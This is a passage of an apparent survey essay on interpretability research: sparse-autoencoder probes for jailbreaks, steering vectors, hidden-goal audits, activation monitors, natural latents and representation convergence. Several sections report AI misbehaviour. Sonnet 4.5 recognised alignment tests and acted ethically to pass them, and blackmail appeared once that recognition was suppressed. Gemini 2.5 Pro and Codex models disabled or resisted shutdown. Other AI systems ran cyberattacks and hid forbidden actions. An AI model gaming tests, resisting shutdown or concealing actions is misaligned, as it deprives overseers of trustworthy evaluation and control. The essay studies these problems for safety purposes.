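In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared how well ordinary linear probes and probes built on autoencoder features detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and some of the jailbreaks used for testing were not in the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on these new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and worked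 on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Reconstruction error may explain part of this result. A probe with weights w computes w · x from an activation x. Since x is the reconstruction x̂ plus an error e:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe applied only to the reconstruction loses the last term. In the earlier example, the autoencoder rebuilt (6, 2, 1) as (4, 2, 2), which explained 0.88 of the variance. A probe with weights (1, 0, −1) gives 5 on the original and 2 on the reconstruction. A reconstruction can be accurate overall and still lose most of the signal a particular probe uses. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on reconstructions did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations.

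In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested interpretable features on 113 datasets and under conditions that ought to favour them: small training sets, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The features sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good simpler method.

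These tests suit probes, since the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models give made-up answers came across features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. Steering with these features could make a model give a made-up answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought the field had invested too much in them.

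### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. This result was misleading, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for this recognition using a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the usual version of this technique, one prompt suggests a test and the other suggests real use, and the researcher subtracts one activation from the other:

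v = activation(test) − activation(real use)

Subtracting a multiple of this vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations partly suppressed its recognition of tests, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, although Nanda's team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests are artificial and the suppression was incomplete. The experiment does suggest that the 0% was misleading, but only if the vector has no other relevant effect. If it also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might make a well-behaved model act badly. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the same vector in situations that the model already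 takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, subtracting the vector would be doing more than hiding the test.

There is some reason for caution, because several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for. Those vectors may have only stopped the model from writing about tests while it still recognised them, or the vector that increased blackmail may have had a second effect. A fuller account of the mechanism would settle this better than more steering.

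The case also only partly fits DeepMind's advice. According to Nanda and colleagues, the work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful during the research. DeepMind's team accepts this kind of exploration but wants to limit it, ideally to about two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that tests their findings.

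### Catching a problem and ruling one out

Researchers can sometimes explain a worrying behaviour without looking inside the model. Nanda's team studied a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

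Google DeepMind's interpretability team now wants to answer questions such as whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. It describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The team considers interpretability good at finding the main causes of a behaviour but weak at explaining it completely or precisely, so it has chosen uses that don't require certainty.

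It is much easier to show that a model has a hidden goal than to show that it doesn't. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a tool detects half of those while raising a false alarm on 1% of the others. A model that the tool flags has about an 85% chance of having a hidden goal, up from 10% before the test, but a model that it doesn't flag still has about a 5% chance.

| Result | Share of all models, with a hidden goal | Share of all models, without one | Probability of a hidden goal |
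|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.0% | 0.9% | 85% |
| No alarm | 5.0% | 89.1% | 5% |

An alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 85%, but no alarm lowers it only to 5%. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda making the same point, that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment but failing to find it "tells us little".

In practice nobody knows the detection rate. Researchers can estimate it by training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. In an early exercise, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and Nanda and colleagues point out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since found that AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders can succeed without the training data, which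 is a much better test. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so this method could overestimate the detection rate.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable, and monitors based on such translations already run in production.

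One of the team's priorities is to catch misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, a growing concern as models become able to do more without writing. Another is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such a case, researchers often have to work out what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation led to the decision. They can vary the context, run the model again and examine its activations. AI agents have begun to help them locate the parts of the network involved.

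The team still does basic science, studying how models think, at several levels of detail, and how they generalise from their training. Lindsey's reason is partly practical, since Anthropic needs to anticipate how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

Lindsey says the monitors can already reveal problems that a model's writing does not, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. False alarms alone would make any such monitor hard to depend on. A monitor that checks a million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would give people a thousand false alarms to investigate every day. Setting a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real problems. Generated descriptions also often contain confabulations, so it seems sensible to use the monitors alongside other checks.

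### Can a terabyte have a short description?

DeepMind and Anthropic both treat a complete account as a reasonable goal that has proved too hard for now. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A large model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation of it short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to years of effort with little practical benefit. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns across a whole network that correspond to high-level properties.

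Counting supports part of this argument. A description k bits long can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, while the text of a long book is about 8 million, so a book could specify a terabyte-sized network exactly only if the network could be compressed by a factor of a million. Some compression must be possible, because trained networks are far from random, but they also learn a huge number of arbitrary facts. The birthdays of a million people, if spread evenly over the year, take about 8.5 million bits to record in any encoding, which is enough to fill the book.

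One doesn't need all the dates to understand how the network recalls them, though. Suppose it combines a person's name with the idea of a birthday and uses the result to look up a stored date. That one-sentence explanation can be tested, because changing the name should change the date, and damaging the lookup should disrupt the network's answers about everyone. It doesn't predict anybody's birthday, but people who want to know how the network works rarely need it to. Physicists likewise predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, without tracking individual molecules. So irreducible detail rules out a short, complete description of the network, but particular questions may still have short answers.

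Some safety questions, however, depend on the details. If a model behaves well except when a prompt contains one secret phrase, "this model behaves well" accurately summarizes nearly everything it does but is useless to an auditor. Unlike the details of a gas, a single backdoor does not average out. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore seems to count strongly against proving a model safe by understanding all of it, but only weakly against finding out why a model did a particular thing.

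Their complaint about practical results was fairer in early 2025 than it is now. Natural language autoencoders have since helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. The top-down approach also has problems. The vector in the Sonnet 4.5 case is close to the kind of tool they favour, and the main doubt about it is what else it contained.

Some of the apparent complexity may not be real. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies links that exist only because features share a crowded residual stream. If one feature writes along a direction that slightly overlaps with the direction another reads, the weights link them whether or not the link is useful to the network. With 28,000 features on each side, there are 784 million possible links, and almost none would be exactly zero. If researchers could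 identify and remove the irrelevant and harmful links, a much sparser network would remain.

Anthropic's researchers had already noticed that many of these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they connected were never active together. This makes the task look less hopeless than one would expect from the number of weights. But a link that goes unused on ordinary text might still matter on an unusual prompt, so deleting it could remove the behaviour an auditor wants to find.

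### From naming concepts to predicting thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute known for his warnings about the dangers of AI, argued in October 2026 that naming the concepts inside a network does not amount to predicting its thoughts.

Part of the gap is the step Chalmers describes from concepts to propositions. With 100 active features there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and a list of features doesn't indicate which ones belong together. Even if researchers could recover whole propositions, they would still need to know what conclusions those propositions will lead to in the model. Similarly, a weak chess player could read a complete list of a grandmaster's considerations and still not know the next move.

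This standard may be too demanding if taken strictly. Predicting every move of a grandmaster would require playing like one, and people can understand a chess program quite well without being able to do that. A more reasonable standard is to predict how a model's behaviour will change when something else changes. testingthewaters proposes a similar standard that emphasises novel situations.

Some explanations have led to correct predictions. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere claimed that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and it does. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, researchers could predict from one named concept that the test results would change, but not by how much. Researchers also used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake, which they then found in ordinary models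 too.

The record of prediction is worse for odd behaviours in larger models. Karvonen and colleagues found that none of the tools they tested for reading activations helped a language model predict which prompt edits would change another model's behaviour. So Yudkowsky's objection seems right about most current translations, and is a good reason not to treat a readable description as an explanation. But researchers have made successful predictions where they traced a mechanism or tested a concept by changing it, so the objection doesn't show that prediction is impossible.

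### The reply from those who still want a complete account

Some supporters of the larger goal worry that the pragmatic approach will harm the field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that research on a model's internals takes a lot of resources but is judged against methods that need far fewer. The research that survives is then whatever beats those simpler methods on some score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The post argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

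Nanda and colleagues accept part of this worry. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception, so they advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task differs from the actual goal. They also reply that a task can measure understanding itself, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behaviour. This seems a good but limited answer, because both examples concern one behaviour at a time, and a complete account is supposed to cover behaviours nobody has thought to test.

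A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues objects more broadly that people who insist on a payoff within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team says this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they would like some of it to continue. They think the next researcher to choose a project should probably take the pragmatic approach, because curiosity already attracts plenty of people to undirected research.

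Leo Gao published his defence of the ambitious goal within days of DeepMind's announcement. The Sonnet 4.5 case is a good example of his argument about debugging. Steering changed the behaviour, but it left open whether the vector had only removed the model's recognition of tests or had also done something else. A researcher who knew the mechanism would not have to guess. That researcher may not need an account of the whole network, though, because an explanation of how the model recognises tests and acts on them might be enough.

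Cammarata is more optimistic and expects AI agents to run large-scale experiments on neurons. If he is right that neurons are already legible, that would remove the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries, one of the main obstacles on DeepMind's list. It would help much less with the others, because a readable network can still compensate when researchers disable part of it, and an agent's behaviour still depends on thousands of randomly sampled tokens.

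## Do networks form the concepts that people use?

All the methods so far describe a network's internals in ordinary language. A researcher labels a neuron "Colorado", or a verbalizer writes a paragraph of English about an activation. These descriptions can be accurate only if the network represents something that matches them. A network could have a separate neuron for each of its categories, with no superposition, and still be hard to translate because its categories were unlike any that people use.

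### Why the concepts might match

Shared data is the most obvious reason to expect networks to form human concepts. A language model learns from text that people wrote using their own categories. Something like the concept of an animal helps it predict what follows "The vet examined the". Shared tasks are another reason. A program that drives a car has to tell pedestrians from lamp posts for much the same reasons as a human driver.

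Limited capacity also pushes networks towards general concepts, because a network that can't store every dog separately has to store what dogs have in common. But two learners could compress the same data in different ways unless the structure of the world makes some categories more useful than others. "Dog" is a useful category because knowing that something is a dog helps a learner predict its legs, its fur and the noises it makes. A learner has little reason to form the category "dog seen on a Tuesday", which allows no predictions beyond those that "dog" already allows.

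Any of these conditions can fail. A network that predicts how proteins fold performs a task that people don't, and a network that learns a game by playing against itself uses no human data. A network with extra capacity can also form concepts beyond everyday ones, as Cammarata's larger image classifiers did.

### When a translation must exist

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has long argued that the structure of the world mostly determines which concepts a mind forms. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will arrive at much the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. His reason is that only a small summary of any system matters for predicting things far away from it. For example, predicting how a car will affect traffic requires knowing its position and speed, but not the arrangement of its atoms.

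Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a concept has to carry over from one mind to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the link between the observations with hidden variables of their own, called latents, which may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ, can be worked out from Bob's, whatever he uses. She has this guarantee exactly when Λ has two properties:

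- Mediation: once Λ is known, the observations have nothing more to do with each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either part is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part gives no further information about the other.

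For example, suppose somebody picks one of two coins, which land heads 70% and 30% of the time, and flips it in two batches of 100. The choice of coin satisfies mediation, because the batches are independent once the coin is known. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because the 70% coin fails to land mostly heads in only about 2 of every 100,000 batches. With one flip per batch, redundancy fails, because a single flip suggests the wrong coin 30% of the time.

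In the proof, Bob's latent also has to account for everything the two batches have in common. Both batches reveal which coin it was, so his latent must contain that information, though he may describe the coin in a strange way or mix it with other facts. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, and Alice's concept would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. The same goes for X₂. The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

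This theorem is a real reason to expect some human concepts inside any good model of the world, but its assumptions are demanding. The agents must make the same predictions, and an AI system may predict much better than a person does. They must also agree on how to divide the world into separate observations, and some observations have no natural latent. Many concepts that matter for safety are unlikely to be natural latents, since one usually can't detect sycophancy, for example, from an arbitrary small piece of a conversation. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. It also allows the network to have any number of concepts that people lack.

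### Whether separate networks agree

Wentworth and Lorell support the hypothesis partly with evidence that different networks end up with similar internals. Much of this evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

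"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that networks' representations will converge more as networks scale up. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also shows mathematically what networks might converge on. Some training methods push the dot product of two items' representations towards the logarithm of how much more often the items occur together than chance would predict. For example, if dogs and leads each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. When every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, these ratios are the same for images and text, so a network trained on the images and one trained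 on the text should learn the same pattern of similarities.

Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because their dimensions have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar:

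1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record the activations.
2. For each image, find the 10 others whose activations are most similar in the vision model. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
3. Count how many of the 10 neighbours are the same and divide by 10. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs.

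For item i and k neighbours, with N^a and N^b the sets of neighbours in the two networks:

score for i = |N^a(i) ∩ N^b(i)| / k

Identical sets of neighbours score 1, and random sets of k neighbours from n items score about k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 here. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, so an image and its caption typically shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. That is far above chance, but the researchers left open whether the large remaining gap from full agreement was noise or a real difference.

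### Tests of convergence

Some measures of similarity go up as networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two causes. Networks with longer activations look more alike on measures that compare the whole pattern of distances. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, so the best one may score fairly high by chance.

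Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair. Doing this 200 times gives a level τ that only 5% of meaningless comparisons exceed. The corrected score is:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. On one widely used measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score hardly changed, at about 0.85. The networks agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats the contrast between local and global agreement as still open to interpretation, because the measures that survived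 the correction and those that didn't differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the neighbour score also has a weakness, which is that two networks can agree because they have few items to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both networks choose it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model, just as sensibly, finds a caption about the same make of car. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed in agreement.

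When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within each category differently. Neither better language models nor richer captions removed this difference.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. Koepke and colleagues had found that, among newer language models, better ones no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that this depended on the captions. With short, noisy captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with vision models was 0.26 on one dataset and 0.46 on another. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66,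 and it was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Ability in mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement, which makes sense if the knowledge that language and vision models share is about the visible world.

Agreement between image and text models rose above 0.3 when the captions were good. Two models trained on the same kind of data reach about 0.5, which is a more informative benchmark than the theoretical maximum of 1 because even two language models don't come close to 1.

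Agreement on broad categories such as "car" and "bridge" helps translation a lot. It helps less with the distinctions that safety depends on, such as the difference between lying and writing a character who lies. Some differences may also be unavoidable. Huh and colleagues point out that a photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that no description conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

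Networks that agree with each other may also still not agree with people. The networks in these tests learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems. Two networks could even agree on every example and still have a concept different from the human one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state is active for horses, and also for cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". A similarity score isn't enough to tell which reading is right, so one has to look at what the network uses the state for.

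### Chess without human teachers

AlphaZero is a better test of whether human concepts arise without human data. Given only the rules, DeepMind's program learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It saw no human games, so any human concept it has must come from chess itself.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). Many came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, into which developers had written human knowledge such as the value of the pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. Others were simpler, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The researchers computed the value of each concept for positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict it from AlphaZero's activations. They repeated this for each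 layer and for many stages of training, which showed where in the network and when in training each concept became readable.

The probes predicted many of the concepts well from the trained network, but much less well from the untrained one. This is good evidence that the structure of chess favours some human concepts, since AlphaZero had no other source for them. But probes can't show that AlphaZero uses this information to choose its moves, or how much of its knowledge falls outside existing human concepts.

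In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people may not have. They searched for directions in its activations that separated its chosen line of play from weaker alternatives. Most such directions are not useful, so they applied two filters. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then choose better moves in new positions. They also required that activations from human games explain the direction less well than activations from AlphaZero's own games.

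Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles in which a concept pointed to the best move, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw only positions and moves, with no names or definitions for the concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

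This is the best evidence so far that people can learn a concept that a machine found first, but the study was small. Each grandmaster saw only a few dozen puzzles, so the smallest improvement may amount to one extra correct answer, and practice could explain some of the larger ones. The researchers had also selected concepts that another learner could pick up from examples, so we learn that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are teachable, but we learn little about the ones they excluded. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and most people might not have been able to learn the same concepts.

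Language models can form structure of this kind too. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite a model trained only on chess games in text notation. It contained a map of the 8 × 8 board and an estimate of the players' skill. Unlike AlphaZero, it could have picked up human habits from the games.

### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a useful concept that people lack, people could give it a name, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between two parties who categorize the world differently. When a machine's concept is described in existing words, people may assume that the machine means what they would mean. A new word would avoid that assumption, and people could reuse it in conversation,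 which they can't do with a list of 4,096 numbers.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, represented by its own list of numbers. Training adjusts only those numbers, using examples of responses that do or don't show the concept. Afterwards, anyone can use the word in a prompt. In early demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

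Those demonstrations mostly tested the easier direction, in which people teach the model a word for something they already understand. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Kim, Geirhos and Oyvind Tafjord, made some progress in the other direction. The researchers asked a model to explain its new words in ordinary English, then tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt instead of the word. A good explanation should make the model behave the same way as the word does. This sometimes revealed "machine-only synonyms", existing words that seem unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on the model.

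Such synonyms call for caution, because a person can use a word to change a model's behaviour reliably without understanding what the word means. The AlphaZero study used a stricter test, in which grandmasters had to apply the concepts themselves in new positions. A new word for a machine concept should probably pass the same test before anyone counts it as a translation.

### How the J-lens finds unspoken words

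The opposite approach is to keep the existing vocabulary and find out how much of a model it covers. The J-lens does this for language models. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find what a model is poised to say, meaning words that an activation makes more likely at some later point, whether or not the model ever outputs them:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer and a token. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at all later ones. The resulting table is called a Jacobian.
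2. Repeat this for many tokens in a thousand prompts, and average the tables. This gives a single grid of numbers, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J, then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every vocabulary entry.
4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read the words at the top.

In symbols:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

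Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the final grid that produces the scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging in the second step is essential. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 on one prompt and 0.6 on another. The average is 0.5, so the direction generally tends to bring up spiders. If the push instead raised the score by 1 on one prompt and lowered it by 1 on the other, the average would be 0, and the lens would not show this context-dependent effect.

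So each vocabulary entry gets a direction at each layer. About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists of words are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

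For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activates the "spider" direction in the middle layers before the model answers "8". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

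Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have used the animal to work out the number. If the "ant" direction already contained a bit of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A model can also use the same direction for several purposes. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". One would expect this of a concept, but not of a stored answer to one question. Swaps were less reliable in the full test, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in a form that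 the lens doesn't capture.

### What happens when the J-space is removed

To find out what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They spared the directions for words that the model was about to output, so as to disrupt its reasoning and not its output directly. The model remained fluent and could still judge whether a text was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps then held information that the J-space would otherwise hold.

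The same division appears within a single text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one form, and the J-lens captures only the form it uses for answering questions.

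The J-space accounts for only a small part of a model's activity. Its share of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain, was never more than 10%. For two reasons, this doesn't imply that people could understand at most a tenth of a model.

Variance is a poor measure of how much part of an activation pattern affects a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then used each part, at equal strength, to try to change which item the model reported thinking of. The inside part put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, and the outside part did so in only 5%. In a similar test of reasoning, swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials and swapping the outside part changed it in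 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

Much of what lies outside the J-space can be described in human terms. When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it keeps track of how many characters it has used. No number appeared in the J-lens during this task, and swapping the J-lens directions that represent numbers didn't affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer. The count is a human concept in both cases, but the model has it in a form it can put into words only when a question requires it. Sparse autoencoder features also support this view, since most of those outside the J-space concerned syntax and similar bookkeeping.

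The J-lens also cannot show that all of the model's concepts are human ones. It has one direction for each vocabulary entry, so it always outputs existing words, even if none of them fits. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the words it listed. These lists might be noise, or they might reflect concepts that take several words to name or have no name. Like a list of features, the lens's output doesn't show how the words relate to each other. Natural language autoencoders can express such relations, but with a greater risk of confabulation.

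### What people can put into words

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired this work. According to that theory, people are conscious of whatever enters a shared "workspace" in the brain. People cannot report most of what their brains do, such as how they recognise faces or parse sentences. They also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on choice blindness, they fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, and note that a language model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it added them.

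If this is right, a model's words can at best reveal the concepts it reasons with, and researchers will have to study its automatic processing from outside, as they do with people. This matters for safety because a harmful behaviour could become automatic with enough training. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

They also suggest why a language model's reasoning would be so close to words. It can only produce tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient. People also move and see, and they can think in images. On this account, a language model that also generates images should develop a visual part of its workspace. If it did, the good fit between words and reasoning in today's models would partly result from how developers build them, and might not last.

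### What would settle the question

No single experiment could settle whether networks form the concepts that people use, because the answer may differ from one concept to the next. For a concept that people already have, the test is to find cases where the network's version and the human version would give different answers. A feature for deception should be active for a lie told in an unfamiliar way, but not for a surprising, honest answer. How often the network disagrees with people should be compared with how often people disagree with one another about the same cases. Researchers who measure the similarity between image and text models make a similar comparison, using the score for two models trained on the same kind of data.

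Networks trained without human data could show which concepts come from the world rather than from people. AlphaZero has done this for chess, but chess has simple rules and a clear goal. A model trained only on video or sensor readings would be a harder test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers could also check whether the human concepts that appear in such a model are the ones that come closest to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions. If concepts that clearly fail the conditions appeared just as often, the theorem would not explain the match between the model's concepts and people's.

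For concepts that people lack, researchers could repeat the grandmaster study with more participants and a control group who practise for the same time without seeing the machine's solutions. The control group matters most, because without it researchers can't tell whether participants learned the concept or just got used to the puzzles. The study should also include randomly chosen concepts, because testing only those that a weaker network can learn would make the share of teachable concepts look too high.

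Researchers could also measure how much of a model's behaviour each kind of concept accounts for. They could remove the features that have ordinary names, then those that people have learned to use under new names, and test what the model can still do. The exact shares would depend on the dictionary, since separately trained dictionaries often contain different features, but the trend across increasingly capable models might still be clear. If the share that depends on features nobody can name or learn stayed small as models improved, Wentworth's hypothesis would have passed its most important test.

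## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

To measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on each kind of concept, researchers need a list of the model's features. But two dictionaries trained on the same model give two different lists. If both fit the model equally well, the network may have no single correct translation. This matters for safety because an auditor who finds no feature for deceiving users in one list might have found one in the other.

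### Two pairs of features for the same data

Suppose every activation has two numbers, and a researcher has recorded three activations. Either of two pairs of features can rebuild them.

| Activation | With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) | With C = (2, 1) and D = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3A + 3B | C + D |
| (4, 5) | 4A + 5B | C + 2D |
| (5, 4) | 5A + 4B | 2C + D |

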